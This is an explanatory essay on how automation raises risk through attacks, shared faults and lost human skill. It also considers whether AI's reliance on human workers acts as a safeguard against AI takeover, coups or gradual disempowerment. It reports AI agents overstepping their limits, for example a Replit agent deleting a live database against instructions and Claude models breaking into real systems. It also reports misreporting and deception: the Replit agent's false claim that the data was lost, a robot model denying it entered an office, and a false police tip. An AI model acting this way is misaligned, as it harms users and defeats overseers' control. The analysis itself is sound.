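Defenders found the flaws first, and five days after the fixes came out, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of the mass exploitation that had been feared (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). Five days is a short period, and a careful intruder would try to hide a successful break-in. But many sites were probably still waiting for the repair, so attackers should have had close to their greatest advantage.

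Defence may be faster than the number of slow organisations suggests, partly because many of them share suppliers that can protect them without their having to adopt AI themselves. A company that hosts 100,000 websites can install a fix on all of them, and an email provider that improves its fraud filter protects every customer at once, including offices that still keep their accounts on paper. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that AI lets defenders test their own systems for weaknesses before attackers do. Google, for example, has built language models into its tools for testing open-source software.

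Slow digitisation protects records from being copied remotely, but slow adoption of AI does not. Nobody abroad can copy the paper pension files in the Pennsylvania mine. A firm that has put its customer records online has given up that protection, even if it doesn't use AI.

One episode can't settle whether attackers have a general advantage, but it suggests a narrower worry about organizations without technical staff. The BBC could restrict its website within days because it has staff who handle such emergencies. A small shop may have a website that a contractor built ten years ago, with no automatic updates and nobody who understands the software it runs on. AI makes it easier for criminals to look for sites like that one, and better tools at Microsoft or the BBC do little to protect them.

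## How automated processes fail, spread faults and come under attack

An intruder might steal customer records through a shop's old website, but can't empty the till over the internet. If the shop later lets software pay its suppliers and unlock its doors, an intruder who controls the software can do both, and a faulty update can trigger either by accident. This example illustrates the claim that closing the deployment gap would make the world more dangerous.

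Automation can raise risk in four ways. It puts more money and equipment within reach of a remote attacker, lets faults cause damage faster than people can respond, makes many organisations depend on the same software, and leaves people without the skill or the means to take over. Past accidents and attacks include examples of all four. But people who do the same work by hand also make mistakes, and those rarely make the news, so a list of automated disasters can't show whether automation is more dangerous overall.

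### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear power plants. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't easily see. It is tightly coupled if each step follows quickly from the last, with no time to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely hurts another. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and engineers know most of the ways it can fail.

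Perrow's main case was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from a reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators thought the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling that would have protected the reactor. Perrow used "normal" to mean that some such combination of small faults will happen eventually, however careful the staff are, not that it will happen often. Extra safety devices may not prevent it, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

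The theory is hard to test, since it is easy to call a system complex once it has failed. Researchers at Berkeley also found that American aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seem to meet both of Perrow's conditions, had run for years with very few serious accidents. They gave much of the credit to constant training and to rules that let junior staff stop an operation. Calling accidents inevitable therefore seems too strong, but the theory is still useful for judging the effect of connecting systems. A firm that gives an AI agent access to its email, accounts and bank has joined three systems that a clerk used to keep apart. A misleading email can then lead to a payment before anyone has time to question it.

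### What an attacker can reach

In December 2015, attackers used the computers that control the switches in Ukraine's grid to cut off electricity to more than 225,000 people. A U.S. Senate committee report says the attack could well have been worse if Ukraine had not run its grid by hand more than most American utilities did. Staff went to the substations and worked the switches themselves, and most customers had power again within about six hours. The ability to run a process by hand when the automatic system fails is called a manual fallback.

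US senators Angus King and Jim Risch concluded that the country should consider bringing back some manual equipment. Their Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which became law in December 2019 as part of a defence bill, required the Department of Energy to look for ways to replace networked controls with simpler ones, according to Senator Risch's office (2019). The trade publication Utility Dive reports that the options included "retro" technology and procedures that human operators control. Senator King's office said an attacker would then have to physically touch the equipment.

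The law funded research but did not require utilities to change anything. The Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)* describes a two-year pilot programme in the national laboratories, a working group to evaluate the results, and a national engineering strategy. The sums were small for a national grid: according to PubKGroup, an earlier version of the bill, which the Senate passed in December 2018, would have provided $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for the working group.

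Manual controls also slow work down when no attack is under way. After a storm, an operator with remote switches can restore power to a town in minutes, while a crew without them has to drive to each substation. Going back to manual control therefore makes most sense for the few devices whose misuse would do the worst damage, such as equipment that takes months to replace.

In a more recent attack, in October 2026, thieves used the cryptocurrency exchange Binance's own AI to help steal about $6.3 billion from it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. The intruders spent five months getting into employees' computers, then used one of them and an internal AI tool to take over two developers' systems. Nine days later they emptied five online wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes, and went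 on to others. The unauthorised withdrawals lasted nearly four hours, according to *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (Radar Digital, 2026). The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

It is unclear how much difference the AI tool made. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that it was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The intruders might have found another route without the tool. Still, a tool that lets employees act across many systems is useful to anyone who can pass for an employee, and firms are installing many such tools.

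By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of what the thieves took. Much of the loss was reversible only because somebody could still block the money after it had moved. Binance has responded by spending more on AI-enabled detection, The Jerusalem Post reports. That adds another system that can go wrong, but a person could hardly have saved the XRP, which was gone within four minutes. The later withdrawals went on long enough that a person might have stopped some of them.

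### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Faults can spread just as fast without an attacker. Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its own software. The US market regulator, the SEC (2013), traced the loss to a function that Knight no longer used but had left in its order-sending program. A code change in 2005 had broken the function. In late July 2012, Knight's staff made a mistake while installing new code, which let some orders set the function running again. It couldn't detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

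While filling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. According to the SEC's order, the firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. The loss pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

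The loss works out at about $10 million for each minute of trading. If it built up evenly, staff who found and stopped the fault in five minutes would still have cost the firm $50 million. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* describes how the system went on trading while staff looked for the cause. At one point they removed the new code from the servers where it had been working properly, which made the problem worse. The operators Perrow describes at Three Mile Island had made the same kind of error by responding sensibly to the fault they thought they had.

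Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that mentioned an error in the program. The firm hadn't designed these emails as alarms, and nobody acted on them. It also had no automatic check comparing outgoing orders with customers' orders, and its tool for monitoring financial risk couldn't stop trading. A rule that halted the program once it had traded ten times as many shares as customers had ordered would probably have stopped it within seconds.

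So the missing safeguard was more automation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had made the general point three decades earlier, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that failures which develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. In her view, if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

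### When everyone runs the same software

Knight's fault mostly hurt Knight, but a fault at the security company CrowdStrike disrupted many other organizations. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers worldwide. The update required 21 pieces of data, but the installed software supplied only 20, and the mismatch crashed the machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

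The repair took far longer than the fault because many of the crashed computers couldn't download a correction. A technician had to restart each of these and delete the file by hand. If that took 15 minutes per computer, fixing all 8.5 million would have needed more than 2 million hours of work, or about 1,000 people working for a year. In the meantime, some Indian airlines wrote boarding passes by hand, which was slow but got people onto planes.

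A shared supplier can also spread repairs, as when a hosting company fixes 100,000 websites at once. The supplier can keep most of this advantage and still limit the damage from its own mistakes by releasing each update to a few customers first. CrowdStrike had sent this type of update to all its customers at once. If it had started with 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. It has since introduced staged releases, although these make the last customers wait longer for protection when an update is good.

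Two firms that buy AI models from different companies don't share a supplier, but their models may still make the same mistakes, which is a less visible form of shared dependence. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested more than 350 models for this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

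Shared mistakes weaken a popular safeguard, in which one model checks another's work. Suppose that each model misses 5% of fraudulent invoices. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.25% of them. If half of the invoices that fool the first model also fool the second, both miss 2.5%, ten times as many. A firm that tested each model separately would not detect this overlap.

### The people who are supposed to take over

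Most automated systems have a person in reserve, and Bainbridge's paper explains why that person may not be much use. Physical skills get worse without practice, and people remember best the knowledge they use often. A former expert who has spent years watching a machine may therefore be a beginner again. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, and the job then requires more skill than average. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned by running plants manually, and that the next generation would never have had the chance.

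Air France Flight 447 is the best-known accident of this kind. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and less than five minutes later it hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau found in 2012 that the two co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude when the speed readings fail. The airline may never have given them enough practice to acquire this skill, so they had not necessarily lost it.

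Some evidence suggests that AI has the same effect. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. This may mean that the doctors became noticeably worse within months, but the study wasn't a randomised trial, and changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall.

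Monitoring an automated process is no easier than taking it over. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where little happened. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic system can also correct for a developing fault, which hides the fault until the system can no longer compensate. She advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

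When a firm automates decisions because a machine makes them better or faster than people, the supervisor cannot check each one in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Many people who oversee AI agents are now in this position, including the Anthropic employees who would need half their week to read what their agents write.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. An accounts department that processed invoices manually on one working day in 20 would give up only about 5% of the labour it had saved. But practice helps only if enough people remain. If a department shrinks from 20 clerks to four, they can handle a fifth of the invoices in an emergency, so somebody has to decide in advance which suppliers get paid first.

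### The strike on a school in Minab

People can also fail as a safeguard when a machine gives them more decisions than they have time to consider. Some press reports say this happened in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, when a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Reports that cite American officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

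Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reports. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. Several teams could have worked at the same time, and planners may have chosen many of the targets months earlier. Outdated intelligence can also lead to a strike on the wrong building without any AI. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the strike isn't evidence that automation caused the deaths or that human approval prevents such mistakes.

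### Agents that act on real systems

The damage from AI agents is better documented in software, though the known losses are small. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database after he had told it to make no changes. The agent then wrongly reported that he couldn't recover the data. Replit responded by separating customers' test databases from their live ones, a precaution careful software teams took long before AI.

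Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened during security tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online, and the systems were real. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

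A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder incidents, in which Claude got round access restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In one, a model sent the police a false tip about a murder (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*). Anthropic says the incidents had minimal real-world impact, but it doesn't name the organisations involved, so outsiders can't easily check this.

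We can't estimate from these cases how often agents cause losses. Anthropic found its incidents by searching an enormous archive, which few firms could do, and a firm that loses money to its own agent has good reason to keep quiet. But in each case, as at Knight, an ordinary setup mistake or a missing barrier let software act on something real.

### Safe in text, less safe with a robot

Mistakes by robots are more serious because they can injure people. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first by describing each situation in text and then by having the models control a simulated robot in it. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and Fable 5.1 denied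 having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues stress that they designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these are not rates to expect in the real world.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models from several companies five dangerous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a lithium power bank in a pot of water. The models refused 73% of the requests in text but only 18–25% when they controlled a simulated robot. Six of the models then controlled a real two-armed robot. When they directed the position of its grippers, they refused in 18% of 612 trials, almost the same as in the simulation.

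Some models mistook a doll for a bag, so poor vision explains part of this, but not all. When the models were given a list of the objects and asked for a plan in text, they refused to put the power bank in water in 68 of 70 attempts, but they never refused when given the same list and control of the simulated robot. No model refused the burner instruction in the simulation either, and in the 174 real trials where a model complied with that instruction, there was no mention of pressure, explosion or fire. A firm that used a second model to supervise the first could easily have missed this danger.

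*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) reports more encouraging results for some models. Alt wrote harmless-sounding requests for scenes with a hidden danger, such as putting away a knife when the only free surface is a child's toy box. Across 11,480 attempts, six models took the dangerous action 14% of the time in chat and 47% in a robot simulator. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable change.

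It isn't clear why closed models did so much better in Alt's tests than in Sun and colleagues'. Both studies tested two of the same OpenAI models, so better training since the earlier study can't fully explain the difference. Alt's robot had a command for speaking to its operator, which may have made it easier for a model to decline, but this is a guess. In 73% of the dangerous attempts, the model had pointed out the hazard before going ahead, so recognising a hazard isn't enough to make a model decline.

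Models also differ in what they do in an emergency. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), models controlled a simulated armed delivery robot. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking its way in 21 of 30 runs, while three newer or rival models never shot anyone. The set-up is extreme, since few buyers will arm a delivery robot. The lesson from all four studies is that buyers should test the particular model in the particular robot, because good behaviour in chat predicts little about how a model will behave in a robot.

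### The mistakes that machines prevent

Driverless taxis provide the best evidence on the other side. Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless cars with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. Waymo's later results, covering 127 million driverless miles through September 2025, show about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

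These are the company's own figures, and they come mostly from warm, carefully mapped cities. They don't measure the safety of rival cars with different sensors and software. It was also too early to compare deaths, because American drivers cause roughly 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles and would have been expected to cause fewer than two over the same distance. But the reduction in injuries is far too large to be due to chance, and only an enormous bias in the comparison could reverse it.

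Driverless cars share faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. Later that month, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. The cars could treat a junction with no working lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff for confirmation. This had worked when one car needed help at a time, but during the power cut so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up.

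Even so, the comparison with people favours the machines. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year. If driverless cars halved that, they would save 200,000 lives over ten years, so a shared fault that struck once a decade would have to kill that many people to cancel out the benefit. Nothing in Waymo's record suggests a fault on that scale, although an attacker who gained control of a fleet much larger than Waymo's might cause that many deaths.

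In medicine, too, automation removed many mistakes, but it also introduced some that nobody had made on paper. At a Boston hospital, Bates and colleagues (1998) found that serious medication errors fell by 55% after doctors began to enter prescriptions in a computer, which removed illegible handwriting and checked the doses. Koppel and colleagues (2005) studied a comparable system at another hospital and identified 22 kinds of error that it made more likely, partly because staff had to look through many screens to see one patient's drugs. The Boston study counted errors before and after the change, while Koppel and colleagues mostly catalogued new risks, so the two results don't cancel out.

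### Limiting how much one fault can do

People tend to make many small, separate mistakes, while software makes fewer but can repeat one of them everywhere. In an invented example, 1,000 clerks make 100,000 payments a day and get 1% wrong. Software that replaces them gets 0.1% wrong, but once every four years a bad update ruins a whole day's payments. A third option is the same software with an automatic stop that halts all payments once 1% of the day's payments have gone wrong.

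| | Clerks | Software | Software with automatic stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wrong payments a year (250 working days) | 250,000 | About 50,000 | About 25,000 |
| Wrong payments on the worst day | About 1,000 | 100,000 | About 1,000 |

Without the stop, the software is five times better than the clerks on average but 100 times worse on its worst day. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much more damage late payments do when they happen all at once. A hundred thousand spread over a year are a nuisance, but the same number on one day could put suppliers out of business. With the stop, the software is still better on average and is no worse than the clerks on its worst day.

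The design of the process therefore matters more than how much of it is automated. The most valuable feature is a limit on what one fault or one stolen password can do before an independent person or system intervenes. Knight had no such limit, and CrowdStrike's customers got the faulty update all at once. AI agents can be limited by narrow permissions, spending caps, and a check that doesn't rely on a similar model. A simple rule, such as refusing any payment to an account the firm has never paid before, may catch faults or attacks that a second model would miss.

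An automatic stop works only if it detects the fault, and wrong payments that look ordinary wouldn't trigger it, so the firm also needs a way to reverse them. Delaying large payments by a day does little harm and gives somebody a chance to object. Nobody can call back a missile or a dose of the wrong drug, so the decision to launch one or give the other justifies slower checks by people who have the time and information to say no.

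An automated process also has to be safe to stop. Invoices can wait until Monday, but an aircraft has to stay in the air and a hospital has to keep treating patients, so both need a fallback that staff have practised. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might require the greatest spending on training. That training is also the easiest thing for a manager looking for savings to cut.

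Some dangers are simple enough for a person standing nearby to stop. During one of Anthropic's experiments with a robot dog, a team told it to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although another team's table was less than five metres away. The robot followed the command correctly, but the team had made an arithmetic mistake. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone.

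## Whether AI's dependence on human workers is a safeguard

The organiser could stop the robot dog because a person was standing close enough to grab it. People also have a less direct hold over AI, since the computers it runs on need electricity, spare parts and repairs that human workers provide. This may make it harder for an AI system to turn against people, in which case automation could weaken a protection that nobody designed. The argument has five steps:

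1. AI runs on computers, which need power, chips, repairs and buildings.
2. People still supply these things.
3. An AI system that disabled or defied humanity would lose them.
4. Automation removes this dependence.
5. So automation removes a safeguard.

### How well the steps hold

Computers wear out. In a January 2026 post on what she calls self-sufficient AI, Cotra compares them to living bodies, which have to keep repairing themselves. An AI system could get by with less hardware for a while by making its software more efficient, but it would eventually run out of improvements. If 5% of a data centre's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after 13 years. But they would be no use if the local power station ran out of fuel in the first month.

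People still do much of this work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate how long that will last. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, but she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count them.

Some of these people do work that a machine could do, but they cost less. If an AI system lost its workers, the cost of a robot relative to a wage would no longer matter, so the tiny share of tasks for which robots are cost-competitive overstates how much AI needs people. But the system couldn't use robots that nobody had built, and their high cost is a good reason why firms have bought so few.

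The third step is the weakest, because it treats disabling humanity and defying it as the same thing. As Cotra points out, AI systems that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would soon stop working. But a system that defied a government while most people went on working might lose very little. The staff of a power station may not know about the defiance, and if they stopped work in protest, they would also cut off power to the local hospital. Disconnecting a single data centre would do much less harm, but somebody would have to know which one, and the system may have copies elsewhere.

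Automation would also have to reach nearly every job in the chain before AI could do without people. If sustaining AI takes 20 million people, automating 99% of their work still leaves 200,000, and reducing that to 2,000 requires automating 99.99%. If the AI industry grows tenfold in the meantime, ten times as many people would remain in each case. Cotra thinks dependence on people could stop being a safeguard long before the number needed reaches zero, because an AI system that needs only a few hundred or a few thousand people might find enough willing helpers, or coerce them.

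### AI that could maintain itself

Cotra counts AI as self-sufficient if AI systems, together with their robots, mines, factories and power stations, could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They clearly couldn't today. In January she thought they might be able to within five years, and more likely than not within ten.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median guess is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

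Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about robots' bodies. Lee doubts that engineers are close to matching the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. He also thinks people underrate durability, since a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow isn't much use. Six years before the conversation, he had watched small delivery robots work well on a university campus and expected to see them everywhere soon. The company that makes them is now far bigger, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack good brains. If she is right, better software could make existing bodies far more useful.

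They also disagree about know-how that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip plants. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn the rest by trial and error.

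Her first reply works better for chip plants than for the thousands of less profitable jobs that support them, such as replacing a cable on a telephone pole. She expects general-purpose robots to take over these jobs, and doubts that regulation or culture will delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years. That may be true of the AI companies themselves, but her definition of the industry also includes mines, ports and power grids, whose operators face the same costs and missing records as other old organisations.

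Even Lee's slower forecast is only partly reassuring. He thinks an AI model could in theory run a society a decade or more before robots can do everything, by giving instructions to people who wear cameras and earpieces, though he hopes they wouldn't put up with it. Such a system would still need many workers, but it would depend less on any one of them. An engineer who refuses to repair a chip-making machine has power because few others know how, and would have much less if anyone with an earpiece could do the repair.

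### Machines that build machines

In "The Industrial Explosion" (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe how AI could transform physical production. At first, AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. They estimate that this stock of machines could double about once a year with current physical technology. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the same sequence, and the natural resources that could limit it, in "When will AI transform the physical world?"

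If the number of robots doubled every year, 10,000 would become about 10 million in ten years. Lee thinks AI would need robots on roughly that scale, so AI's dependence on human workers could end within a decade or so of the first self-copying factories, if the robots could do every job.

However, "The Industrial Explosion" is about how fast production could grow, and such growth doesn't require or imply a hostile AI. In the first phase the essay describes, human labour becomes more valuable to AI because only people can do the physical work. Anyone who uses the essay to support the dependence argument must also assume that AI systems would want to act against people and would wait until they no longer needed them.

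"What Failure Looks Like" (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is closer to the worry about automation, but it is mainly about people's dependence on machines. Christiano describes two ways people could lose control. In the first, AI gets much better at goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, than at what people really want, such as being safe, and society gradually loses the ability to notice and correct the difference. In the second, some AI systems seek influence and behave well only while that helps them get it. People come to rely on so much automation that they couldn't recover if much of it failed at once, and then a war or cyberattack sets off a chain of failures.

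In Christiano's account, AI systems become dangerous once people can't manage without them. That could happen long before the systems can mine quartz or make chips without human workers. His account is therefore a better argument for keeping manual fallbacks than for keeping human workers in AI's supply chain.

### Paying, threatening and not caring

An AI system that needs workers could pay them. People often work for clients they have never met, and the theft from Binance in October 2026 began with a fake job interview. Cotra accepts that AI systems could manipulate or coerce people into building what they need, perhaps in secret. But hiring a dozen people under a false name is much easier than directing millions who know they are keeping a hostile system running. So dependence on human workers still limits an AI system openly at war with most of humanity, but does little to stop one that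 most people regard as an ordinary employer.

AI might also be able to hold power over the people it depends on by controlling a few connected systems. Medieval lords depended on peasants for all their food, but the lords governed because they had the weapons and the courts. The peasants did have some bargaining power, which grew when the Black Death made labour scarce. An AI system that controlled a country's payments or its armed forces could be in a similar position to the lords. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI could take over the world and keep robust control while still needing people for important physical tasks. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that a takeover wouldn't require superhuman intelligence, because AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources.

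On this view, dependence gives an AI system a reason to keep people alive and working, but not to obey them. It also means that the order in which a country automates different kinds of work matters. In another post, Ajeya Cotra imagines a much later stage when every country relies on a fully automated military, and says that taking over would then be trivial for AI systems that wanted to. A country that automated its weapons before its mines could face that danger while its AI still needed millions of miners and electricians.

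Dependence on human workers deters an AI system from harming people only if the system is trying to keep running and understands what it needs to do so. It would not stop a system that miscalculates, or one that helps a person release an engineered virus because the person asked. Such systems could do enormous damage, but automating the supply chain would not remove a safeguard against them, because dependence never provided one.

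The last objection is that people may keep legal control of automated industry. A power station with no staff can still have an owner, a regulator and an off switch. Cotra's thought experiment is about what machines could do if everyone were dead, so it doesn't cover what living people would allow. Even if the last step of the argument is correct and automation removes one safeguard, others could keep the risk low.

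Legal control does need somebody to enforce it, though. If a court orders a data centre to close, but machines run the gates, the switches and the backup power, the order will work only if the machines carry it out. Keeping people at a few such points would be fairly cheap. For example, putting 20 technicians with manual circuit breakers at each of 1,000 large data centres would take 20,000 people, far fewer than automation might replace. The technicians would need to know when to act and have permission to do so.

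### Institutions that no longer need people

Owners and regulators are a safeguard only if they act in the public's interest. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) that they could stop doing so even if no AI is hostile. In their view, companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Employers have to offer wages that attract workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If machines can fill these roles more cheaply, these institutions have less reason to serve people.

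Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A long general strike would soon leave it short of money. If it gets 80% from a few highly automated companies instead, it can outlast the strike. Those companies can also spend some of their profits lobbying for favorable laws, making it harder for everyone else to reverse the change. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of influence in the economy, politics and culture to reinforce one another in this way until people can't recover control. This can happen without anyone intending it, because any firm or country that holds back from automating may lose to a competitor that doesn't.

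David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that liberal democracy is an aberration that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. This is partly right, but economic usefulness can't be the whole explanation. Retired people do little paid work, but democratic governments still treat them as important because they vote. Norway became rich from oil without becoming less democratic. Neither example settles the question, since pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still needed its workers afterwards. But they do suggest that voting rights can long outlast the conditions that produced them.

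The most detailed published criticism is Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which objects that the theory includes only feedback that makes matters worse, although societies also notice what is happening to them and react. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds it implausible that people would slide towards catastrophe without organised opposition, and expects serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives. Countries might then go in different directions, and some could reverse course.

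This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or inevitable, but the opposition might still lose. Strikes have been one of the main tools of organised resistance, and they work only while employers need the strikers. Opposition is therefore likely to be most effective early, while most people still have jobs, but at that stage they may not yet feel threatened.

Other critics think people could live off the machines by owning shares in the companies or by having the state tax the companies and distribute the money. They argue that human owners keep control as long as they understand what their AI systems are doing and can redirect them. That seems right, but most people own few shares, and property rights protect people only if the government is willing to enforce them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, praises its point about culture.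 Until now, a culture that made its people unproductive tended to die out. Once machines do the work, a society could adopt ideas that are very bad for people and still prosper.

### Soldiers who can refuse

Rulers need people even more directly when they use force. In August 1991, a coup attempt by Soviet hardliners failed partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the army removed him, and his troops took part in the crackdown under other officers.

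Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that AI could remove the check on power that comes from needing human workers. Even dictators rely on soldiers to fight, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, which spreads power through society. AI systems that obey one person could replace these people. The report identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and argues that coups could happen even in established democracies. It also warns of secret loyalties, where a model appears to serve a government or company but actually serves somebody else.

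Even people who would obey orders make a coup harder, because any of them might reveal it. If a plot needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is less than 1 in 20,000. If machines reduce the number of people needed to ten, that chance rises to about 90%. Real conspirators choose allies they trust, so these odds are only an illustration, but they show why replacing most of the people could matter a great deal even if a few remain.

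According to the report, armed forces will be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but competition may push them to move too quickly. Developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders, and it might do so more reliably than frightened young soldiers. But soldiers decide individually, while every copy of a model shares the same training, so a few people with access to that training could remove the refusal from every copy. Forethought recommends rules for how governments use advanced AI, closer oversight of the leading AI projects, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers, all of which would make such tampering harder.

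A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* connects this danger with the fear of hostile AI. People who seize power with AI have to trust it, and can't easily get other people to help control it. If the AI had aims of its own, the coup would give it an excellent opportunity to pursue them.

### The dispute of November 2026

Mostly researchers discussed these ideas until the autumn of 2026, when the heads of AI companies began to argue about them in public. In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they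 think it is good, and urged the audience to reject the consensus. OpenAI's website published an essay based on the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on November 18 as Ball's personal view.

The writer Ruxandra Teslo met the same resignation soon after she moved to San Francisco. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who did not want a superintelligent AI to rule humanity but saw no other outcome, and who thought AI rule much better than everyone dying.

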